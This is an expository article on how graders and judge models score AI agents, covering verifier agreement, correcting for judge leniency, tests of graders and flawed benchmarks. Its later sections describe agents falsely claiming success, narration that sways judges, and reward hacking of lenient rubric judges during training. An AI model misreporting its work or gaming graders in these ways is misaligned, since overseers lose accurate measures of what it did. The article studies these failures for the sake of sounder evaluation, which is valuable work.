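The rule about permission covers steps such as paying at a checkout, but it also applies to the workbook run, where the agent had permission to edit the file. The run therefore fails on process as well as outcome, even though the grader makes allowances for problems outside an agent's control.

Two of the outcome successes in the table are questionable, because the user may have received nothing. In one task, the user asks the agent to find a face wash and "then buy it on Amazon", but the rubric requires the agent to stop just before the purchase. This is sensible because a test shouldn't spend real money. But "success" then means the agent was ready to buy, and whoever publishes the success rate should say so. Counting a request for missing information as a success raises a similar problem.

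Process and outcome scores can differ widely. On WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, the verifier gave GPT-5 a process success rate of 63.5% and an outcome success rate of 39.9%. Obstacles don't explain the whole difference, because a process score of 0.8 counts as a success and a run can reach 0.8 despite a mistake that ruins the result.

### How well the verifier agrees with people

To test the verifier, the researchers built CUAVerifierBench, which has human labels for both process and outcome. It contains 246 runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. In-house experts labelled 140 of them, and annotators working for Browserbase labelled the other 106, with at least two people judging each run.

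The researchers compared the verifier's outcome verdicts with those of two older graders, WebJudge and the one from WebVoyager. They also ran the older graders on GPT-5.2, the model the verifier uses.

| Grader | In-house: failures passed | In-house: successes failed | Browserbase: failures passed | Browserbase: successes failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
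| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

In its main comparison, the paper reports a false positive rate near zero for its verifier and rates of at least 45% for WebVoyager and 22% for WebJudge. Much of that gap exists because the older graders used older models. When all three use GPT-5.2, the verifier still passes the fewest failed runs, but partly because it is strict, as it also fails nearly a third of the successful ones. The Browserbase figures are the fairer test, because the researchers tuned the verifier on the in-house runs.

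They also report that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. They measure this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the Browserbase outcomes, kappa was 0.58 between the verifier and the human labels, and between 0.53 and 0.57 among the annotators.

But the annotators could revise those human labels after reading the verifier's verdict and reasoning. Their initial judgments, made before they saw it, agreed less with the verifier (kappa 0.39) than with each other (0.57). They then changed 34 outcome judgments, 31 of them from success to failure, in line with the verifier.

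The annotators may have deferred to the verifier because it sounded confident, or its verdicts may have revealed real mistakes. At least some mistakes were real. One annotator had passed an agent that found the right page of Brooklyn neighbourhood maps and extracted their names, but never gave the user the list. The annotator wrote that they learned from the verdict to distinguish "found the info" from "delivered the info". Showing some annotators deliberately wrong verdicts would have helped separate the two explanations, but the study didn't do this.

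Before seeing the verdict, two annotators agreed less often on process labels (72.8%) than on outcome labels (79.6%). The verifier's agreement with them on process (kappa 0.43) was about the same as their agreement with each other. A process score is therefore worth having, but it's less reliable than an outcome score.

### What a reasonable user would accept

The verifier's outcome grade depends on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. This standard allows for trivial faults, such as rounding $5.95 to $6. But it also makes the grade depend on the user's intent again, since someone has to decide what the user cared about.

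In the researchers' test case, a user asks for a restaurant table through Resy and gets one through OpenTable. They assume that the user mainly wants the table and is flexible about the website unless the request says otherwise, so they count the outcome as a success. Yet their list of agent errors includes "platform non-compliance", which covers silently switching to another source. The two rules are compatible if a run can contain an error and still succeed, but a grader could cite the first to pass the run or the second to fail it.

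The user might have had a reason to name Resy, such as a gift voucher. A grader can't tell that from the run, so the evaluator should decide beforehand whether the website is a requirement. If the rubric scores the booking and the website separately, the grader can report "booked, but not through Resy" without anyone having to guess how much the user minds.

The OpenTable user at least has somewhere to eat, but no reasonable user would open the unedited workbook and consider the job done. The reasonable-user question is about the result at the end of the run. To give credit for the workbook, a grader would have to ask instead whether the user could complain about how the agent behaved.

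Sensible people can also disagree about whether the end state counts as a success. A Microsoft expert reviewed 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had marked as successes and judged 8 of them failures. In one of those 8, the user wanted the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent chose one whose picture was a phone screenshot.

Sometimes a grader has to look beyond the instruction because following it would hurt the user. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks for a module that retries the payment, but the logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation got lost. An agent that builds exactly what the owner requested will charge customers twice.

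Their benchmark, TiGanEval, has 64 software and research tasks of this kind. The true need in each task consists of five checkable requirements, which the researchers fix before the run and an agent can discover from the project. The opening instruction covers at most two of them, and a run succeeds only if it meets all five. Eight leading models had success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower with this partial instruction than with the full specification. Letting them submit up to four times, with feedback on what went wrong, closed only part of the gap.

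Grading by intent makes the test stricter here. Because the requirements already exist, the grader can't infer from a pleasant run what the user must have wanted. The method depends on the researchers being right about the true need, and the user in these tests is simulated.

### Deciding that a task was impossible

Contract law has a useful distinction for blocked tasks. The model commercial contract rules from UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute for private law, separate a duty to achieve a specific result from a duty of best efforts. Under the official comments (UNIDROIT, 2004), a distributor who promises 15,000 sales in a year and makes 13,000 has failed to perform, however hard it worked. A distributor who promises only "best efforts" to expand sales has to do what a reasonable firm would do in its place.

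The contract's wording and the level of risk both help to show whether someone owes a promised result or only proper care. Launching a satellite, when 22% of past launches have failed, calls only for proper care. Delivering 20 tons of steel on a set date is simple enough to count as a promised result, and editing a workbook is much closer to that.

An obstacle can excuse a party that promised a result. Under article 7.1.7 of the later edition, UNIDROIT (2016), the obstacle must be outside the party's control and not something it could reasonably have foreseen or overcome, and the party must notify the other side. The rule excuses "non-performance" but doesn't count it as performance. Similarly, the agent at the login wall should have its process score protected if it clearly reports the obstacle, but the outcome is still a failure.

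If the user says what to do when the task is impossible, a correct report that it's impossible can be the deliverable. The AirAsia request did this, so "there are no flights on those dates" would have been a complete answer if it were true. The grader has to check such a report, or agents could pass by declaring hard tasks impossible. The Universal Verifier accepts a claim that something doesn't exist if the agent looked in the relevant places and the thing isn't commonly known to exist. It fails an agent that names the best hockey team in a conference after checking only one of the conference's two divisions.

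Judge models are poor at recognising impossible steps. *OSWorld-Pro* divides 305 long computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which depend on earlier ones. For each step in the recorded runs, human annotators marked which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. They marked a subgoal as infeasible if, for example, a required file was missing or a menu option didn't exist. Making a substitute file counted as a solution only if the file was a valid replacement.

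Wang and colleagues then compared judge models with the annotators, using a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to the "yes" and "no" labels. The best judge, GPT-5.6-Sol at its highest reasoning setting, scored 94.3 on completion, close to the human reviewers' 97.6. On feasibility it scored 61.9, compared with the reviewers' 91.6.

The judge was too optimistic about feasibility, calling the subgoal infeasible in 5.1% of cases, compared with 15.3% for the annotators. More reasoning made this worse, since the same model without reasoning called it infeasible in 9.7% of cases. The researchers suspect that feasibility is partly subjective, because a missing option may turn up in a menu that nobody has opened. Still, two people agreed well on feasibility when they judged it independently, with a kappa of 0.847.

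A process score that forgives obstacles works only if the judge notices them. Otherwise, the judge will blame the agent for stopping. A grader impressed by effort may also prefer an agent that refuses to stop. The agents that were slowest to give up on something impossible produced the longest logs. Claude Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on each infeasible subgoal it attempted, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 39.8 and MiniMax M3 spent 80.7.

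The main score in *OSWorld-Pro* is the share of tasks in which the agent completed every subgoal that the annotators considered feasible. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 77.7%. Wang and colleagues state this scoring rule, and it is fair to the agents, but a task can count towards the 77.7% even if the agent left part of the user's request undone because it was impossible.

### Credit for admitting failure

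Language models often present guesses as facts, partly because of how they are graded, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance, including SWE-bench, where agents repair software.

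They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*. A correct answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) A model that is 60% sure would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain, while one that is 90% sure would expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer.

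Like ordinary marking, the rule gives no points for abstaining. It discourages bluffing by penalizing errors, so an evaluator can accept the whole argument without counting an honest failure as a success.

Suppose agent A delivers 60 of 100 tasks and admits that it failed at the other 40. Agent B delivers 62 and falsely claims success on the other 38. Ordinary marking puts B ahead, 62 to 60. With a threshold of 0.75, each false claim loses 3 points, so A scores 60 and B scores 62 − 38 × 3 = −52. That ranking makes sense for anyone who has to act on the agents' claims, but a reader can't tell from −52 how often B delivers.

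Reporting delivery and honesty as separate figures is clearer. The delivery rate is 60% for A and 62% for B. The honesty score, the share of failed runs in which the agent said it had failed, is 100% for A and 0% for B. Averaging them is a mistake, because an agent that declined every task would have a perfect honesty score and deliver nothing.

Later training methods combine correctness and honesty about confidence in one formula without counting an honest failure as a success. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the model states its confidence *p* along with its answer. In one version, the reward is *v* − (*p* − *v*)², where *v* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence gets −0.81, and one given with 20% confidence gets −0.04. At any stated confidence, the reward is at most zero for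 a wrong answer and at least zero for a correct one.

An agent has less excuse for bluffing than a model answering a trivia question from memory. If it isn't sure whether it saved the workbook, it can usually open the file and look.

### When asking is the right result

An agent that asks a question may be avoiding a serious mistake or leaving the work undone. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 programming and database tasks that require asking, by removing or blurring three to five pieces of information in each. For example, one task requires the number of "quick pit stops" but doesn't define "quick". Each gap has to prevent a correct result, have a single right answer, and be impossible to fill by searching or guessing. The agent can use a tool to ask a simulated human, which answers only questions about a real gap.

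By this standard, "Shall I apply this?" is a bad question, because the user had already asked for the edit and the agent learns nothing from the answer. Asking whether two identical orders an hour apart are duplicates could be a good question, if nothing in the workbook settles it and the user would mind losing a real order.

Too many questions are a problem as well. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, notes that excess questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result. Trinh and colleagues therefore score questions on precision, the share that concern a real gap, and recall, the share of gaps that the agent resolves. Their Ask-F1 score combines the two:

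Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

The models tested, from early 2026, were bad at knowing when to ask for missing information. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, but only 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask.

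In HiL-Bench, asking a question doesn't itself count towards the pass rate. If the agent asks a good question, it gets an answer and carries on, and the grader checks the finished work. This seems the best arrangement, because a useful question can still raise the pass rate by helping the agent complete the task correctly.

A run that ends with the question is harder to score. The Universal Verifier's rules count the outcome as a success if the request lacked information. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks are ambiguous, and an agent asks a sensible question on all 20 and delivers 50 of the rest. Its success rate under that rule is 70%, although only 50 users have what they asked for. The rule would also favour some agents for reasons largely unrelated to ability. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes a benchmark of 285 underspecified tasks on which models differed widely in how they sought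 clarification.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by separately recording completion, compliance with the user's constraints, and requests for clarification. The paper accepts that waiting for an answer can be appropriate, but still marks the task as incomplete. Each of the 48 tasks has a full version and six versions with something vague or missing. Huang, Li and colleagues ran every version with 20 combinations of model and harness, for a total of 20,160 runs.

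Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so the researchers estimated what answers might have achieved. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they replaced the result with that agent's average result on the full version of the task. If an agent asks and fails in 40 of 100 runs, succeeds in 30 of the others, and succeeds on 75% of the full versions, the estimate is 30 + 40 × 0.75 = 60 successes, compared with 30 observed. The estimate is probably generous, since it assumes that a single request would get the agent all the missing information.

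Vague or missing goals lowered completion by 57.2 percentage points on average, partly because agents stopped to ask. Vague or missing constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but lowered compliance by 73.0. The estimates suggest that answering agents' questions would rescue much of the unfinished work but prevent few of the broken constraints, presumably because an agent that doesn't know about a rule has no reason to ask about it. Huang and colleagues count a broken constraint even if nobody told the agent about it. That shows how the omission harms the user, but the broken constraint isn't always the agent's fault.

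An agent can also choose an interpretation, say which one it chose, and do the work. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, classifies this separately from asking a question and from failing to notice the ambiguity. This approach suits tasks where a wrong guess is easy to undo. An agent unsure about the orders placed an hour apart could leave the original sheet unchanged, save a cleaned copy with the totals, and list the rows it treated as duplicates. The grader then has a file to check, and a user who meant something else can see which rows to restore.

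## How to measure a grader's leniency and correct for it

The success rate that a grader reports includes the successful runs it passed and the failed runs it passed. Let *p* be the true success rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. A share *p* of the runs succeeded, and the grader passes TPR of those. The remaining 1 − *p* failed, and the grader passes FPR of those. The observed pass rate *q* is therefore

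*q* = TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*)

Suppose an agent succeeds at 20% of its tasks, and the grader passes 95% of its successes and 30% of its failures. Then the pass rate is *q* = 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.43, and more than half of the passes are failed runs. A second agent succeeds at 30% of the tasks, but its failures are easier to spot, so the grader passes only 10% of them. Its pass rate is 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.355, which is lower than the first agent's even though it succeeds more often.

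This reversal can happen only because the grader's true positive rate (TPR) or false positive rate (FPR) differs between the two agents. If both rates were the same for the two agents, the gap in pass rates would be the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. The ranking would stay the same, but the gap would shrink. With a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 30%, a real improvement of ten points would appear as 6.5 points.

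An imperfect grader overstates an agent's success rate when the true rate, *p*, is below FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR) and understates it when *p* is above that level. The errors cancel at the threshold, which is 86% for the rates above. A grader that passed 3% of failures and 84% of successes, roughly the strictest judge's rates on single criteria in the investment-banking study, would understate the success rate of any agent that succeeds more than about 16% of the time.

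### Working back to the true rate

Solving the formula for *p* gives an estimate of the true success rate:

*p* = (*q* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the first agent, this is (0.43 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.20. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models.

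To use it, somebody has to check a sample of runs by hand and count how many of the successes and failures the grader passed. Those counts are uncertain, and the correction magnifies the uncertainty because it divides by TPR − FPR. Statisticians call this difference Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad runs equally often. With *n* graded runs, *m*₀ hand-checked failures and *m*₁ hand-checked successes, the variance of the estimate is approximately

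[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + *p*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁] / *J*²

Suppose the grader marks 1,000 of the first agent's runs, and people have checked 100 failures and 100 successes. The 95% interval is then 20% plus or minus 12 points. Marking 10,000 runs would narrow the margin only to 11 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate. Checking more failures helps more. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels would assign about 150 of the 200 checks to failures and 50 to successes, which would reduce the margin to 10 points.

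A simpler way to use 200 hand checks is to draw the runs at random, ignore the judge and report the share that succeeded. In this example, that gives a margin of 5.5 points, half the corrected judge's margin. Lee and colleagues calculated that correcting a judge's scores beats this method only if the judge is right more than about 85% of the time. That threshold assumes that the judge is equally accurate on successes and failures, and that half the runs succeed, which is the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested on human preference votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

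So the correction is worthwhile mainly when you can reuse the same labels for many agents, which assumes that the grader's rates stay the same across agents.

### When the rates differ between agents

Applying the first agent's rates to the second gives (0.355 − 0.30) / 0.65, or 8.5%. The true figure is 30%, so the uncorrected 35.5% was much closer. The correction also widens the first agent's false lead from 7.5 points to 11.5.

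*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same failure in real data. It compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions. Scored against the known answers, Gemma was ahead by 4.8 points. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma was 12.7 points behind, and correcting with shared rates widened that gap to 33.0 points (95% interval, 19.4 to 49.3). The judge's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

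Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer but left an interval of more than 100 points. A method called PPI++ did better. It starts from the hand-checked success rate of a sample of the agent's own runs, then adjusts it for the difference between the judge's pass rate on all the runs and on the sample:

*p* ≈ hand-checked rate + λ × (judge's rate on all runs − judge's rate on the sample)

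The weight λ shrinks towards zero when the judge is poor, so the estimate relies mostly on the hand checks. In the biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, three times its true size.

Fiedler recommends reporting both rates, *J*, and the difference in *J* between the systems being compared, with an interval for each. Even when the data are consistent with an equal *J* for both systems, a shared correction can give a misleading result. This happened on mathematics questions, where the two models were practically tied but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

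A judge's false positive rate differs between agents partly because agents fail in different ways. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, sorted a weak model's wrong answers to trivia questions by type. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that were accurate and incomplete. If 90% of an agent's failures name the wrong person or thing and the other 10% are incomplete, this judge's false positive rate is about 8%. If the split is even, the rate is 34%.

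As agents improve, their failures probably shift towards the second type, so a judge's false positive rate can rise even if the judge stays the same. The Faros audit of failed code patches also suggests this, since its judge scored some models' failures much higher than others'. A false positive rate measured on last year's agents may therefore be unreliable for correcting this year's scores.

### Agreeableness bias

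Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, measured both rates for 14 judge models. Each model wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, then judged all the models' feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models.

Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected under 25% of the invalid feedback, which put their false positive rates above 75%. The researchers call this pattern agreeableness bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, rejecting 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepting only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

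A lenient judge still has high ordinary accuracy when most of the work is good. Only about 7.5% of the labelled feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback would be right about 91% of the time and would estimate the valid share at 94.4% instead of 92.5%. With the same acceptance rates, it would report a 79% success rate for an agent that succeeds at 20% of its tasks. Thakur and colleagues found judges that agreed with people on more than 90% of answers but still gave scores more than ten points off.

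Jain and colleagues tried two remedies, the first of which was a vote among 14 judges. Simple majority voting gave an estimate of one model's share of valid feedback that was off by 14.8 points, mainly because about a tenth of the verdicts were missing or unreadable and the rule counted those against the feedback. Repairing the data cut the largest error to 4.8 points. A "minority veto", which rejects feedback when at least four judges reject it, cut the largest error to 2.8 points.

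The veto corrects less than that figure suggests, because it still accepted 69% of the invalid feedback. Its total was nearly right because it also rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback, and there was so much more valid feedback that the two errors almost cancelled. For an agent with a true success rate of 20%, the same veto would give a measured rate of about 74%. The researchers also needed labelled data to find that four was the best threshold.

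The second remedy was a regression based on the pass-rate formula. The 14 models and 14 judges gave 196 observed pass rates and 42 unknowns, which were a true rate for each model and two rates for each judge. The regression looked for the values that best reproduced the observed pass rates while staying close to the human labels. Without labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, since a high pass rate can mean either good feedback or lenient judges. With labels for one model, the regression matched the veto, and with labels for five, the largest error fell to 1.2 points.

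The regression's 1.2 can't be compared directly with the veto's 2.8. When five of the six labelled models anchor the regression, only one is left to test it on, so 1.2 is the average error over the six ways of leaving one out, while 2.8 is the veto's worst error on any of the six. The six models were also very similar, with 86.5% to 95.4% of their feedback valid. Guessing, without a judge, that the missing model matched the average of the other five would have been off by only 2.3 points on average. The regression also assumes that each judge's rates are the same for every model, which Fiedler's results make doubtful.

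### Five tests of a grader

Before doing any statistics, a developer can learn a lot about a grader by giving it runs whose correct verdict is already clear.

| Test | What a sound grader does | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| Submit nothing | Fails every run | A do-nothing agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks |
| Submit the analysis without the deliverable | Fails every run | Indirect: a run that stopped before booking the ride scored 0.80 in *iOSWorld* |
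| Grade the same work with and without the self-report | Gives the same verdict | Altering the agent's narration made judges pass more failed work, in *Gaming the Judge* |
| Grade only known failures | Fails every run | Judges passed 29.5% or 42.6% of 312 wrong workbooks, depending on the rubric |
| Grade twice | Gives the same verdict | 16.5% of verdicts changed in one setting |

**Submitting nothing** tests the whole benchmark, including any fixed checks. On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that did nothing scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. The do-nothing agent passed only the deliberately impossible requests. These figures come from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues wrote after studying 17 benchmarks. In WebArena, a judge model accepted an empty reply on tasks whose correct answer was "N/A".

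Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found that in seven of them a positive result didn't reliably mean that the agent had done the task. Measuring the do-nothing score takes little work, and publishing it beside the other scores shows readers which score they should treat as zero. Designers can also build this check into the benchmark. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains that the original ProgramBench, which asks agents to recreate a program from its behaviour, keeps a test only if the real program passes it and a dummy program fails it.

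Judge models also need to be tested for leniency. Thakur and colleagues had judge models from 2024 mark a dummy model that answered every trivia question with "Yes" or "Sure". Some, notably Llama-2 70B, marked a significant number of these answers as correct, even though they agreed well with human graders on real answers.

**Submitting the analysis without the deliverable** is the most direct test for the fault in the workbook example. A developer can take 50 runs that edited the workbook correctly, replace each finished file with the original, and remove the editing steps and any claim of completion from the log. If the editing steps stayed, a judge that reads only the log would have good evidence of an edit. Each altered run contains a correct diagnosis and an untouched file. The share of these runs that the grader passes is its false positive rate for well-argued failures.

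**Grading the same work with and without the agent's self-report** shows how much the self-report affects the grade. The comparison should include both successes and failures. If removing the self-report lowers the pass rate only among the failures, the self-report was misleading the grader. If the pass rate also falls among the successes, the grader was relying on the self-report to find the work and needs better access to the files.

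**Grading only known failures** measures the false positive rate directly, but the failures have to resemble those the agents actually produce. A grader that rejects 50 empty files may still pass a workbook with one wrong total. Fifty is also a small sample, so even a grader that passes none of them could have a true false positive rate as high as about 6%.

**Grading twice** measures random error, not leniency, but it can also reveal problems with the evidence. Hasanbeig and colleagues had a judge grade the same workbooks three times. The agents had saved formulas without their computed values, and when the judge worked from those files, 16.5% of its verdicts changed between gradings. It also passed 43% to 52% of one model's wrong outputs. Recalculating the workbooks first roughly halved the share of verdicts that changed and lowered the pass rate for those wrong outputs to between 29.5%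 and 35.2%.

### Agreement, discrimination and stability

A grader can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so Hasanbeig and colleagues assess graders along separate axes. Agreement is whether the grades match expert judgments of which outputs are right. Discrimination is whether the grader can tell different solutions apart, and stability is whether it gives the same verdict when it grades the same solution again. A fourth axis, fidelity, is whether grades follow the task's requirements, including when a solution takes an acceptable alternative route.

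Their own results show why discrimination should be measured alongside agreement, because the rubrics that spread models' scores further apart were worse at ranking the work. They compared their RubricCraft rubrics with plain ones that a model had written without the method. The average scores of three models spread over 10.2 points under the plain rubrics, compared with 4.9 under RubricCraft. Most of the extra spread came from debugging tasks, where the plain rubrics scored one model far above the other two. The plain rubrics ranked nearly complete work above wrong work 81.3% of the time, compared with 88.8% for RubricCraft.

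Graders' verdicts also have to agree with something outside the group, because judges can agree with each other and still be wrong, as in *scBench-Long*. When Yang and colleagues sampled several votes from the same Qwen3 judge, the errors had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97. For MiniMax judges, the correlation was 0.66 to 0.71.

A standard formula from survey statistics treats *K* votes with such a correlation, ρ, as equivalent to *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ) independent votes. Five votes at a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes, and five at 0.69 are equivalent to 1.33.

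Yang and colleagues found that juries of judges from different companies also did worse than independent errors would predict. In Jain and colleagues' study, 14 judges unanimously accepted more than a quarter of the invalid feedback. If each had independently accepted 80% of it, they would have unanimously accepted only about 4%. A unanimous pass from a varied panel is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, at least for faults that language models tend to miss.

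### When the endpoint check is wrong

All of these rates depend on knowing which runs really succeeded. For large sets of runs, that knowledge usually comes from an endpoint check, which can be wrong. A judge that looks lenient may therefore be right to pass work that the check rejected.

The history of SWE-bench Verified strongly supports this objection. OpenAI released the set of 500 programming tasks in August 2024, after software engineers had screened them for faulty tests and unclear descriptions. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138.

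Most of the faults made the grading too strict. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One task's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description didn't mention, so correct solutions that used another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features nobody had asked for. OpenAI audited only tasks that were hard for a strong model, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the roughly 82 faulty tasks alone make up about 16% of it.

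Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which agents also passed 5.2% of the same benchmark's tasks without a correct patch. The benchmark was also contaminated, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. On one of them, its reasoning mentioned an unstated parameter that the hidden tests required, and linked it to a later release of the software.

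OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Less than five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation, estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken as well. Some tests were again too strict, while others covered so little that an incomplete fix could pass. Thin test coverage was the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks according to human reviewers, and in 4.1% according to the automated review.

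The best models' score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent that solved only the sound ones would score about 70%, so the best models must pass at least about a third of the broken ones. A pass on a broken task may reflect a test that checks too little, a lucky guess or a remembered solution.

Errors in the check distort a judge's measured leniency. Suppose a test suite rejects 100 patches, 20 of which are correct. A judge passes 30 of the 100, including 19 of the correct ones. Its false positive rate appears to be 30%, but it passed only 11 of the 80 real failures, or 14%. Tests that are too strict, like most of the faulty ones in SWE-bench Verified, make judges look more lenient than they are. If tests let bad work through, a judge that rejects it will look too harsh.

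The remedy is to have people examine a sample of the runs on which the judge and the check give different verdicts, in both directions, and a smaller sample on which they agree, since both can make the same mistake. Other agents' solutions can show where to look. If several unrelated models reach the same result and it differs from the reference, the reference may be wrong, but their agreement doesn't prove it. When Hasanbeig and colleagues revised rubrics based on such disagreements, reviewer agents judged that 11 of 19 revisions improved the rubrics and 4 made them worse, including some that accepted a mistake shared by all three models.

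Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would contain the results of any audit, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score calculated without the faulty tasks. The second score lets readers see whether a ranking depends on those tasks.

If a grader passes the unedited workbook, the error can't be blamed on faulty checks. In the do-nothing and analysis-only tests, the developer removed the deliverable, so they know it is missing without relying on a reference file or a test suite.

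## What agents learn from a grader that rewards the appearance of success

Developers use grades to improve agents as well as compare them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that scored well. Developers can also fine-tune a model on runs the grader passed, or run an agent several times and keep the highest-scoring result. When the grader rewards the appearance of success, all of these methods favor failures that look finished over obvious failures.

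### One round of training

Suppose an agent attempts 100 hard tasks. It delivers on 10, produces a polished failure that looks finished on 30, and fails obviously on the other 60. The grader passes 90% of the deliveries, 60% of the polished failures and 5% of the obvious ones, which comes to 9 + 18 + 3 = 30 runs. The developer then trains the agent on those 30 runs. For simplicity, assume the retrained agent produces the three kinds of run in the same proportions as those 30.

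| | Before training | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 10% | 30% |
| Polished failures | 30% | 60% |
| Obvious failures | 60% | 10% |
| Reported success rate | 30% | 63.5% |
| Grader's false positive rate | 23% | 52% |

The agent's real success rate has risen by 20 points, but its reported rate has risen by 33.5. Although the grader has not changed, its false positive rate has more than doubled because most of the remaining failures are now the kind it judges least accurately. Correcting the new pass rate with the error rates from before training would give an estimate of 60%, twice the true success rate.

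A second round would raise deliveries to 43%, since the grader still passes them more often than polished failures. An agent can therefore learn to deliver from a lenient grader if it already delivers sometimes. On tasks the agent can't do, every passing run is a failure. Without the 10 deliveries, the grader would pass 18 polished failures and 3 obvious ones, and 86% of the retrained agent's runs would be polished failures. The pass rate would rise from 23% to 52% even though the agent would deliver nothing.

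The example also assumes that the grader never changes, whereas DUET improves the agent and its grader together.

### Training on rubric scores

The closest real test of this loop comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and science questions, with a judge model scoring each answer against a rubric. They ran the training twice in each subject, changing only the judge. Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria on medical answers and 19.8% on science answers, while the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, wrongly credited 4.8% and 5.5%.

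Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria the training judge had newly credited were unanimously rejected by a panel of three stronger models. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Part of the rise could be due to real improvement running out, which would leave mostly errors among the new credits. But the weak judge's scores kept climbing while the panel's levelled off, so training was still producing something that only the weak judge rewarded. The same split appeared on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving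 at the end.

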